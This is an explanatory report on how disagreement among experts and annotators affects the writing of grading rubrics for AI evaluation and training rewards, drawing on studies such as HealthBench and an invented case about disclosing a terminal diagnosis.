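# How to handle disagreement among experts and annotators when writing grading rubrics for AI

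## What a grading rubric is and where disagreement enters it

A grading rubric is a list of written criteria, usually with points attached, for scoring an answer to a question. Rubrics come from education, where examiners use them to make marking consistent. AI developers adopted them for questions where a program cannot check the answer against a single right one, such as a request for legal advice or a worried message about a symptom. Each criterion is one checkable statement, such as "advises seeing a doctor today", and its weight is the number of points it adds or subtracts. The judge is whoever applies the finished rubric to an answer, either a person or, increasingly, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT).

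*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubrics by how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Atomic rubrics make disagreement easiest to see, because each disagreement is tied to a specific criterion. They also take a great deal of expert labour. For HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. For PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for each of 1,100 tasks.

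With that many authors, some will disagree. A rubric's author panel is the group of people whose judgments decide what goes into it. A contested criterion is one that some of the panel want and others reject.

### How a rubric produces a score

Rubric writers usually pick weights from a fixed scale. PRBench's scale runs from −10 to +10, excluding zero. A weight of 8 or more marks something the answer fails without, 1 to 3 marks a nice-to-have detail, and −8 or lower marks an error that makes the answer invalid or harmful. *MoReBench* (2025), a set of moral dilemmas with rubrics by philosophers, uses the same idea on a scale from −3 to +3.

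The judge then decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer meets it. The usual score is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *I* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Akyürek and colleagues use this formula, following HealthBench, and *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives it as the general form for rubrics written in ordinary language.

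*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case that shows how the scoring works. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint and that his blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It takes away 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never mentioned calling anyone. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which became 0 because scores cannot go below zero. If it had opened with a call for help, it would have earned 17 out of 25, or 0.68.

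So one sentence of advice made the difference between a score of zero and a respectable one. Part of the reason is that the rubric counted the advice twice, rewarding answers that gave it and penalizing answers that left it out. Akyürek and colleagues warn about a related effect: turning a positive criterion into a negative one can lower average scores even when the answers stay the same. To reduce this effect, they offer a second formula that rescales each score between the lowest and highest totals the rubric allows.

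In both formulas, a criterion left out of the rubric counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator. This matters more for a divided panel, because an answer can score a perfect 1.0 while omitting something that several panel members thought essential, and the score won't show the omission.

### Tests and training rewards

Rubrics are mainly used to test models and to provide rewards for training them. In testing, they let developers and buyers compare models on the same questions. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *RubricEval* (2026) describes the use of rubrics in training as increasingly common, and points out that mistakes on single criteria carry through into the final score. The rubrics in the two human-written collections behind *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise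 Comparisons* (2025) are short, averaging 10.4 criteria for a general-purpose prompt and 18.0 for an expert science problem.

If a panel drops a view from a test, the measurement is misleading, but a sceptical reader can at least discount it. Dropping the same view from a training reward is worse. The model gets no reward for expressing the view, and if expressing it makes a rewarded criterion harder to meet, training can discourage it. People who use the model later don't have the rubric in front of them to question.

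### The author does most of the judging

A rubric settles in advance what a good answer contains, so the marker only has to decide whether a given answer contains it. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, measured how much the choice of judge then affects scores. Six configurations of language models, from two model families and with different levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six then graded every answer sheet three times. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort by the model writing the answer changed its score by as much as 0.143 of full marks, while more effort by the judge changed it by at most 0.006. Six expensive judges gave much the same marks as the cheap ones.

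The title slightly overstates the result, because Lin counts the official reference answer as part of the rubric, and nearly all of the rubric's effect comes from that answer. When Lin removed the criteria for twelve of the questions but kept the official answer, reliability (the share of score variance that reflects real differences between answers) barely changed, going from 0.880 to 0.888. When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and the judge's reasoning effort began to matter again.

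When experts disagree on a question, nobody can supply an official answer of that kind. The judge has only the criteria to grade by, and Lin's results are only weak evidence that criteria are enough. The judges scored the six models' essays within 0.04 of one another at every level of guidance, and no human marker scored any of them, so we can't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges failed to distinguish them. In either case, someone other than the judge set the standard.

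Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, examine a more contested subject. They found that many of the philosophers' rubrics in MoReBench broke the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote those rubrics to comply and rescored the original model answers, scores rose by 18.4 points on average. Zhu and Lazar set out to defend the models, and other editors might have rewritten the rubrics differently, but if anything this supports the view that scores depend on how the author words the rubric. Rewording changed the scores far more than changing the judge did in Lin's study.

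### Three different disputes

Experts may disagree about which criteria belong in a rubric, how much each should count, or whether a given answer meets one. In practice, a panel can be close to unanimous on one of these questions and badly split on another.

PRBench has figures for two of them. Independent experts reviewed the finished criteria and accepted 93.9% as accurate, relevant and well made. But when pairs of experts used those criteria to mark real answers to 101 of the tasks, their Cohen's kappa was 0.589. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.) *Autorubric* (2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.532 for two judges marking the output of three AI research tools. They agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 paired judgments, and agreed least on the criteria with the lowest weight. Lawyers who all accept "explains the main risk of litigation"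 as a criterion may still disagree about whether a passing remark satisfies it.

The 93.9% also somewhat overstates the panel's agreement, because the reviewers only said yes or no to criteria that somebody had already written. Agreeing on those is much easier than agreeing on what the list should contain. Zhu and Lazar's comparison suggests how much rubrics can differ when people and models write them from scratch. They compared the philosophers' rubrics for 100 dilemmas with rubrics that eleven language models wrote from the same instructions. Much of what each side wrote was missing from the other's rubrics, with 2,542 instances of a consideration that only the human author had listed and 5,748 that only the model had. They chose dilemmas where the human lists looked most distinctive, so the totals describe those cases rather than moral questions in general.

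Whether a criterion belongs in a rubric and whether its weight is right are separate questions, and Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) measure them separately in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, they found that more of the score rested on requirements that a panel judged less essential. The panel was a language model playing expert personas, so the result suggests a problem but doesn't establish that real experts would agree. Giving every criterion the same weight is still a choice about weights, and *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) argues that several trivial criteria can then outweigh an essential one. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that even with agreed criteria and exact marks on each, the better of two answers can remain undetermined until somebody decides how to trade the criteria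 off against each other.

It helps to know whether people disagree about what a criterion means or about whether it is correct, because the two disagreements need different remedies. Clearer wording can settle whether an answer "advises" something or merely mentions it, but it won't persuade a physician who thinks the advice is wrong.

### Ten physicians and a terminal diagnosis

This report uses an invented case to compare the methods. A daughter tells a chatbot that her father has a terminal illness and does not know it yet, and she asks whether he should be told. Ten physicians form the author panel and vote on five candidate criteria, each worth one point. The developer has four sample answers to grade.

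| Criterion | Physicians in favour | Answer W | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: says that law and custom differ by country | 10 | meets | meets | meets | meets |
| C2: suggests palliative care | 9 | meets | meets | meets | meets |
| C3: avoids guessing how long he will survive | 8 | meets | meets | meets | meets |
| C4: presents asking the father first as a good course | 7 | – | meets | – | meets |
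| C5: presents telling the family first as a good course | 3 | – | – | meets | meets |

The same three physicians want C5 and reject C4, so the panel has two opposing views on whom to approach first. Answer W doesn't address the question, X and Y each take a side, and Z presents both options.

Z is possible only because the panel worded C4 and C5 to require that the answer present something as *a* good course. If the panel had written *the right* course, no coherent answer could have met both criteria, and the panel would have had to choose between them. Equal weights and a judge who makes no mistakes rule out the other two disputes, leaving only the dispute over which criteria belong in the rubric.

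### The options, and what to ask of each

A panel in this position has six broad options, and can combine some of them:

- Consensus filtering keeps only the criteria that all or nearly all of the panel accept.
- Majority inclusion keeps each criterion that more than half of the panel accept.
- Adjudication lets a named person or a small group settle the disputed criteria, with or without a discussion first.
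- Weighting keeps a disputed criterion and adjusts how many points it carries.
- Separate rubrics give each person, persona or community a list of its own.
- A single rubric can also hold rival criteria side by side, so that an answer earns points for presenting each view.

For each of these methods, we can ask what it drops, whether any record shows the omission, and whether somebody can later recover what was dropped.

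The last two questions can have different answers. A note in the documentation that "two disputed items were removed" records the loss but doesn't preserve the items, so nobody can put them back. If the votes are in a spreadsheet on one author's laptop, that author could restore everything, but the people who use the rubric don't know there is anything to restore. A silent loss occurs when a view held on the panel is missing from the rubric and no record shows that anyone dropped it. For example, if the developer publishes only C1 to C4, the list looks complete and sensible, and no reader could guess that three physicians in ten wanted the opposite advice included.

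Part of a panel's job is to remove mistaken criteria, such as one that would reward a dangerous drug dose. Keeping a record of these removals still helps, because a later reader can check that the panel removed an error and not a minority opinion.

### What it would mean to serve people who disagree

Whether a loss matters depends on what the AI is for. Pluralistic alignment means building AI to serve people whose values differ, without assuming one set of values for all. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines it in three ways, which later writers have largely kept, and each definition requires something different from a rubric.

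Overton pluralism means showing the range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. For the daughter, that points towards answer Z. Setting the range is difficult because if the panel makes it too wide, the model presents a fringe opinion as one side of a live debate. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training a single small model to present several viewpoints, whereas earlier work combined the output of several models. The rewards that define the range therefore now have a direct use in training.

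Steerable pluralism means that a model adapts to a chosen viewpoint. If the daughter says that relatives in her family hear such news first, a steerable model gives an answer like Y. If she says that her father has always insisted on knowing everything, it gives an answer like X. A rubric that rewards only X would penalize the model in the first case for doing what the user asked. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization, which fits a model to one user's values, as steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues point out that somebody must decide which viewpoints a user may choose, and that broadly defined groups invite stereotypes.

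Distributional pluralism means matching the spread of views in a population. A model that matched the ten physicians would recommend asking the father first in about seven replies out of ten and telling the family first in about three. This suits simulated surveys better than advice, since the daughter asks once and gets whichever reply comes up. The usual kind of rubric also can't test for distributional pluralism, whatever its criteria, because the score formula grades one answer at a time and a spread of views is a property of many answers.

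*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three definitions contain too little about how values are socially organized and contested, and about who has the power to push for them. The objection also applies to the physicians' seven-to-three split, which depends on who picked the ten physicians and gives patients and relatives no vote.

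## Finding out what kind of disagreement it is

The physicians split seven to three over whether to approach the father or the family first, but the count doesn't show why they differ. One of the three may have misread the question. Another may take "a good course" to mean "what most families would expect". A third may be imagining a country where relatives usually hear such news first, since the daughter never says where she lives. Or all three may have understood everything and still disagree with the other seven about what a doctor owes a dying man. Voting, weighting and the other options are meant for that last situation. In the first three, the panel can often end the dispute by fixing its cause.

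### Four causes and their remedies

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications about annotation (labelling or rating data by hand) and interviewed ten people who had worked on it. They trace annotation problems to five sources. Four apply directly to a panel of rubric authors, and the table below adapts them to the physicians' case.

| Cause | Among the physicians | How to check | Remedy |
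|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Somebody ticks C5 but meant C4 | Ask the same person again later | Correct the vote |
| Vague wording | Two people read "a good course" differently | Ask each of them to restate the criterion | Rewrite it and add examples |
| Missing context | Nobody knows what the father would want | Supply the fact and ask again | Put the fact in the prompt, or reward answers that ask for it |
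| Difference of judgment or value | Some give more weight to the father's right to know, others to the family's role | See whether the split survives the other checks | Choose openly among the six options |

The fifth source of disagreement is who the annotators are, as when a language model supplies ratings that are supposed to capture human preferences. For a rubric panel, this depends on who is recruited.

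Harvey and colleagues suggest handling differences of value the same way as vague wording, by improving the instructions. That suits a team that needs consistent labels, but it is risky for a rubric. Telling the physicians to "assume the patient's right to know comes first" would end their dispute by adopting the majority's view. If the final rubric didn't mention that instruction, readers wouldn't know that the minority's view had been dropped.

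A disagreement can have more than one cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement by whether it comes from the data, the task or the annotators, and points out that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. In that case, rewording a criterion may remove only part of the disagreement.

Mistakes are the easiest cause of disagreement to check for, but calling a dissenting vote a mistake is also the easiest way to dismiss it. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who often treated all low agreement as error. The managers rejected many annotators' work and refused to pay them, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or inadequate data.

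A fairer check is to ask the same person the same question twice. Someone who gives a different answer the second time was probably careless or undecided, while a stable answer suggests a settled view. Few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a library of language technology research, mention such a retest, and nobody has settled how long to wait before asking again.

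The panel can also classify its own disagreements. The annotators behind *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed the answers on which they differed. At first they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers they considered equally right as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and in those cases the annotators usually accepted the other reading as valid.

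Another check is to compare people's reasons. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used social media posts whose annotators had highlighted the words that decided their label. On posts near the boundary between hateful and offensive, pairs of annotators who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as pairs who chose the same label (0.586 on average against 0.568, where 1 means identical highlighting). They had apparently relied on similar words and judged them differently, so carelessness is a poor explanation. The data cover only three annotators per post and include nothing about their backgrounds, so they can't show whether the disagreement came from culture or personal habit. A rubric author can copy the method by asking each panel member to mark the sentence in a sample answer that settled their view.

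### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two people give the same mark. It flatters a panel when most answers pass, because two people who pass nearly everything will usually agree even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. HealthBench gives a convenient example. Its physicians marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time and agreed with one another on 77.5% of cases. Two people who each passed 77% of answers at random would both pass an answer with probability 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.593, and both fail it with probability 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.053. Chance agreement is therefore 0.646, which gives:

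$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

This is approximate because some cases had more than two graders. Still, 77.5% agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every mark is the same. Suppose two judges each pass 95 answers out of 100 but fail a different five. They agree on 90% of the answers, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is −0.05. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found high percentage agreement but kappa-type scores near or below zero among language models that judge safety.

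Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of them, tolerates missing marks, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Its values have the same meaning as kappa's.

Neither number shows why people disagree, and a high score doesn't prove that the marks are right, since people can share a misreading. Raising the score can also make the data worse. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team switched to longer passages to improve agreement, so a remark that a lawyer made three times then counted only once. She thought the repetition mattered because a jury remembers what it hears five times.

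An overall agreement score can also hide where the disagreement is. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination, using the official grading regulation. Alpha was 0.36 overall, but it was 0.75 on ten of the answers and −0.34 on the other five, which all answered the same question. Some candidates had reached the right conclusion on that question without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation doesn't say how to mark such answers. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points out of ten, and the third gave 1 or 2. The disagreement came from this gap in the regulation, so retraining the examiners would not have helped.

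Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 language models grade the answers. On the disputed ones, 22 models scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently reproduced the strict reading. The study is small, with a single dissenting examiner. Even so, an author who had tested the regulation only on a panel of models would probably not have learned that a qualified examiner read it more strictly.

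### What divided the HealthBench physicians

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the most detailed study of why rubric graders disagree. It analyses 60,896 grades from 186 physicians, each recording whether one physician thought one answer met one criterion. Grades for the same answer and criterion form a case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Groups of physicians had already endorsed the 34 shared criteria, so the study covers disagreement about whether answers met the criteria, not about which criteria belonged in the rubric.

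Borgohain and Mariathas first asked why some grades were "met" and others "not met". Their statistical model estimates how lenient each physician is and how easy each criterion is to meet, and treats the remaining variation as unexplained.

| Source of variation in the grades | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Left over | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians may still judge differently, because one who is stricter than her colleagues on some cases and more lenient on others looks average overall, and her differences are counted in the 81.8%.

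The 15.8% is a share of the variation in grades, not of the disagreement between physicians, so even a criterion that every physician marks "not met" contributes to it. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of it, depending on the method. So rewriting the few most disputed criteria would probably not have helped much. The result is weaker evidence about rewriting all 34, because a vagueness they all shared wouldn't show up as a difference between them.

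Other explanations did no better. None of the 300 pairwise comparisons between medical specialties showed a reliable difference. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more evaluative language, but this accounted for about 1.2% of the disagreement. They agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, though this is partly arithmetic, since physicians can't be split on an answer they all pass. Attempts to predict disagreement from the text reached an AUC of 0.58 at best, where 0.5 is chance. Rubric writers can't yet rely on this kind of software to identify contentious cases in advance, so they have to ask people.

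The most promising explanation for the disagreement was missing information. HealthBench's physicians had separately tagged some prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which allowed a comparison across 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
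| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. A separate set of tags showed a similar pattern, with disagreement on 35.3% of cases where the prompt lacked enough context and 25.8% of cases where it had enough.

This supports checking for missing facts early, but it doesn't explain disagreement in general, because the tags account for only about 3.4% of the variation. The tags also describe unaltered prompts, and nobody added the missing facts to see whether the graders then agreed. The result for medical uncertainty doesn't show that doctors agree on medical questions where the evidence is unclear, since two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer admitted the uncertainty.

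The study's main limitation is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When two graders disagree, the split is always one against one, so it doesn't show whether one of them holds a rare view or the profession is evenly divided. If two of the ten physicians on the invented panel were drawn at random to vote on C4, they would disagree 47% of the time and look evenly divided. Another 47% of the time, both would come from the majority, and the minority view would not appear.

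No physician graded the same case twice, either, so the study can't separate firm convictions from passing impressions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite pathologists who, on seeing the same borderline biopsies again, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, a good part of the 81.8% is inconsistency within individuals. Borgohain and Mariathas most want to see a retest next.

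To check whether missing context caused the disagreement over the daughter's question, the panel adds a sentence to the prompt saying that her father has always insisted on knowing everything, and the physicians vote again. If the three dissenters now prefer asking him first, they had been making different assumptions about him than their colleagues. The panel can then keep the added sentence or write a criterion that rewards an answer for asking what the father would want. If the three don't change their votes, missing context wasn't the cause.

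### Whether clearer wording settles a dispute

Unclear wording causes some of the disagreement over a criterion, and many rubric authors assume that rewording the criterion will resolve it. In *Autorubric*, two model judges disagreed on 27.9% of judgments that called for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. Having models find and rewrite the unclear clauses is appealing because it costs far less than reconvening a panel of experts.

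Han and Kim (2026) tested that shortcut in *Agreement Without Alignment*. A model broke each rubric into small clauses, and five model judges applied them to practice items. Han and Kim then selected the clauses the judges disagreed on most, up to half of each rubric and no more than five clauses. An editing model rewrote each selected clause after seeing the disputed items and the judges' reasons. It could also add items on which the judges were unanimous as examples of a pass and a fail. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses drawn at random from the rest. None of the edits used human ratings.

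The trial covered three collections that already had human ratings: SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench, and USR (chatbot conversations). The table gives the change from the original rubric, with 95% confidence intervals. The measure of agreement with people differs between collections, so the last column can't be compared from row to row.

| Collection | Agreement among model judges (alpha) | Agreement with human ratings |
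|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the rewriting made the judges agree more with each other but no more with the experts. Alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and the targeted edits beat the random ones by 0.074, so the judges' disagreement had located clauses that they read differently. HealthBench and USR gave null results for both kinds of agreement. On USR, the gain among judges was below 0.05, which Han and Kim had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. On HealthBench, agreement with humans appeared to fall, but the drop was not statistically significant after correcting for nine tests.

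Han and Kim's explanation is that an editor that never sees human ratings cannot know which reading the human raters had in mind. It picks one, and the judges adopt it. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

The null results may have more ordinary explanations. Only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria were edited, affecting 15% of the graded items, and none of the five came with examples. USR is small, and its judges already agreed on several qualities. A more important limit is that Han and Kim compared the judges with ratings people had given under the old rubric. The human raters never saw the new wording, so the study can't show whether a clearer rubric would have made them agree more with one another.

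Raters also don't always follow the written criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at a USR criterion that covers whether a reply is understandable, but not how well formed it is. The raters failed self-contradictory replies anyway, and no model judge matched more than 8 of the 23 fails. In HelpSteer2, a collection of human ratings of AI answers, raters were told to check facts when scoring "correctness", but their scores have a 0.94 correlation with those for overall helpfulness. Making a criterion clearer won't help a judge match raters who are applying a different one.

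Some rubric edits do improve agreement between AI graders and human raters. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, changed the rubrics that two language models used to score school essays and to check whether answers followed instructions. They measured agreement with human raters by Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters rank the same items. Asking about one criterion at a time improved agreement the most. On the instruction-following task, it raised tau from 0.167 to 0.464 for GPT-4o and from 0.166 to 0.445 for Llama 3.1.

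Adding background and three sample essays had more mixed effects. For word choice in one set of essays, the additions raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. Both models are old, so the direction of these effects is more useful than their size. Han and Kim mention a similar contrast in an earlier benchmark, ResearchRubrics, where concrete examples raised agreement with people and elaborations written by a language model lowered it.

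The source of the examples is one likely reason they helped here and not in Han and Kim's trial. Huynh and colleagues used essays that people had already scored, so each example showed something about how humans read the rubric. Han and Kim's examples showed only what the model judges agreed on. This suggests that rubric authors should include the panel's own marks with sample answers, though the two experiments were quite different and neither tested this explanation directly. Huynh and colleagues also gave the edited rubrics only to the models, so their study, too, does not show whether better wording makes human graders agree.

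Clarifying a criterion can also expose a disagreement hidden by vague wording. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that political and theoretical traditions understand terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints" differently, and that a model applying the rubric has to choose one meaning. A panel may unanimously accept "presents legitimate viewpoints" because each member has different viewpoints in mind. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports a related pattern among model judges. Adding expert knowledge to rubrics raised their agreement by 22% in education and 27% in academic work, where there are shared standards, but lowered it in more subjective fields.

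A simple way to tell the two situations apart is to write out both readings of the disputed criterion and ask every panel member which one they meant. If they all choose the same reading, the wording was at fault and a rewrite will fix it. If they split, a rewrite only chooses one side's reading. One more sentence in the Thai regulation would make the examiners consistent, but somebody would first have to decide whether a right answer without the decisive citation deserves 2 points or 7. The author should record the rejected reading in the rubric's notes, with the number of people who held it.

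### Defects that only look like disagreement

Sometimes people disagree about a criterion because it is badly designed. RIFT, Aich and colleagues' taxonomy of rubric failures, lists nine such defects. Experts compiled it by criticizing 85 rubrics over four rounds, until new rubrics revealed no new problems. The examples in the last column below apply the taxonomy to the daughter's question.

| Defect | What it means | A dispute it could cause |
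|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | An evaluative word with no standard attached | "Is compassionate": one grader wants condolences, another wants plain facts |
| Ungrounded verification | A factual check with no reference or source | "States the law correctly": graders have different countries in mind |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements for a single mark | "Suggests palliative care and avoids guessing survival": an answer does one of the two |
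| Missing criteria | Something the prompt requires that no criterion covers | A grader punishes an evasive answer under whichever criterion comes closest |
| Rigid | A demand narrower than the prompt justifies | "Names a hospice": some graders would accept care at home |
| Redundant criteria | Two criteria for the same behaviour | The panel argues about importance when the trouble is double counting |
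| Hackability | A surface feature that an answer can inflate | "Lists ten options": a grader refuses to reward padding |
| Misaligned | The wrong objective, or a false assumption | "Explains how to write a will": nobody asked |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points that outweigh the main one | Clear headings earn more than answering the question |

The rubric's author can check for some of the defects quickly. A criterion is redundant if removing it would change the points but not what the rubric evaluates. The weights are wrong if an answer that fails the main requirement but meets all the others would still score high.

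Rubric writers have reason to be wary of using a language model to apply the checklist. When Aich and colleagues planted defects in sound rubrics and asked a model to name them, the model was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A classifier trained on numerical measures of rubric quality reached 75.0%, but it compared each damaged rubric with its clean original, which someone writing a new rubric doesn't have.

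Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, ran an earlier version of the taxonomy on the 1,135 physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional, a benchmark built from clinicians' conversations with AI. Five models flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of the criteria as non-atomic. Their average kappa on which criteria were faulty ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the defect. The same models reached 0.74 to 0.88 when grading answers, so they were much better at applying a rubric than at criticizing one.

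Fixing a defect in a rubric can also change what earns credit. Dixit and Hosseini split criteria that asked for "at least one of" or "all of" several things into separate items and regraded the same answers. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores on the affected conversations by up to 15.9 percentage points, and splitting the "all" criteria raised scores by 18.9, though the ranking of the six models stayed the same. They acknowledge that the original wording may have been exactly what its author intended.

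Suppose the physicians had written a single two-point criterion that accepts either asking the father first or telling the family first. Answers X, Y and Z would each earn both points. If an editor splits that criterion into C4 and C5 at one point each, Z keeps two points, while X and Y drop to one. The editor meant only to tidy the rubric, but it now favours answers that present both options, which the panel did not decide.

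The labels "rigid" and "misaligned" need the most care, because applying them often requires a judgment about the substance of the disagreement. In Dixit and Hosseini's study, a majority of the five models gave one of these labels to 55.9% of the physicians' criteria. A reviewer who believes that patients must always hear first could call C5 misaligned, arguing that it rests on a false assumption about medical ethics. The minority's criterion would then be deleted and recorded as an error. An editor working alone can usually merge duplicates or supply a missing source. But no one should delete a criterion as rigid or misaligned until the people who asked for it agree that it is a mistake. If they don't agree, it goes back to the panel as contested.

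## Keeping only the criteria that nearly everyone accepts

Even when the wording is clear and the prompt has all the facts, part of the panel may still want a criterion that the rest reject. The simplest response is consensus filtering, which leaves the criterion out. This is appealing because nobody has to decide who is right.

Developers filter criteria in three ways. Some show the criteria to a panel and delete any that its members dispute. Some tell rubric authors to write only "objective" criteria, to keep doubtful ones out of the draft. Others have several language models apply each criterion to sample answers, and delete those on which the models disagree. These methods measure agreement about different things, so a criterion can pass one and fail another.

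### Deleting what the panel disputes

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure whether AI-generated pictures of culturally important objects seem appropriate to the people whose culture they show. They recruited 27 people from three communities, and each community discussed two objects.

| Community | Participants | Objects |
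|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people in the UK | 10 | Guide cane; braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille) |
| Residents of Tamil Nadu, India | 9 | Mridangam (a drum); Pallanguzhi (a board game) |
| Residents of Kerala, India | 8 | Kasavu saree; Chundan Vallam (a racing boat) |

In online workshops of about an hour, participants considered AI-generated images and real photographs. Blind participants worked from written descriptions, usually with a sighted partner of their choice. For each image, participants said whether it could represent the object to the general public, and why. They then listed the features that mattered most.

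The researchers turned these comments into yes-or-no criteria. They left out features that participants strongly disputed or consistently thought less essential, and aimed for the 5 to 10 core features of each object. For example, participants disagreed about whether an image of a guide cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, so the rubric has no criterion about tape. It requires a long stick with white sections and a tip, and rules out curved handles, wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes. An image counts as appropriate only if it meets every criterion.

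Under that rule, leaving the tape out of the rubric favours the participants who accepted it over those who objected to it, because a picture of a cane with red tape can pass.

A team member checked the rubrics by applying them to the workshop images, and the results matched the majority's judgment on over 80% of them. Participants had disagreed with one another on 33% of the images. Johnson and colleagues note that they wrote the rubrics from the same judgments, so the match might be lower on new images. A comparison with the majority also can't show how well the rubrics serve the people who were in the minority on the disputed images.

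Even after filtering, the community rubrics contained knowledge that a language model's rubrics lacked. Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write criteria for the same objects. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree overlapped substantially with the community's. But its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person, and its rubric for the Mridangam omitted the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one may make fewer such mistakes.

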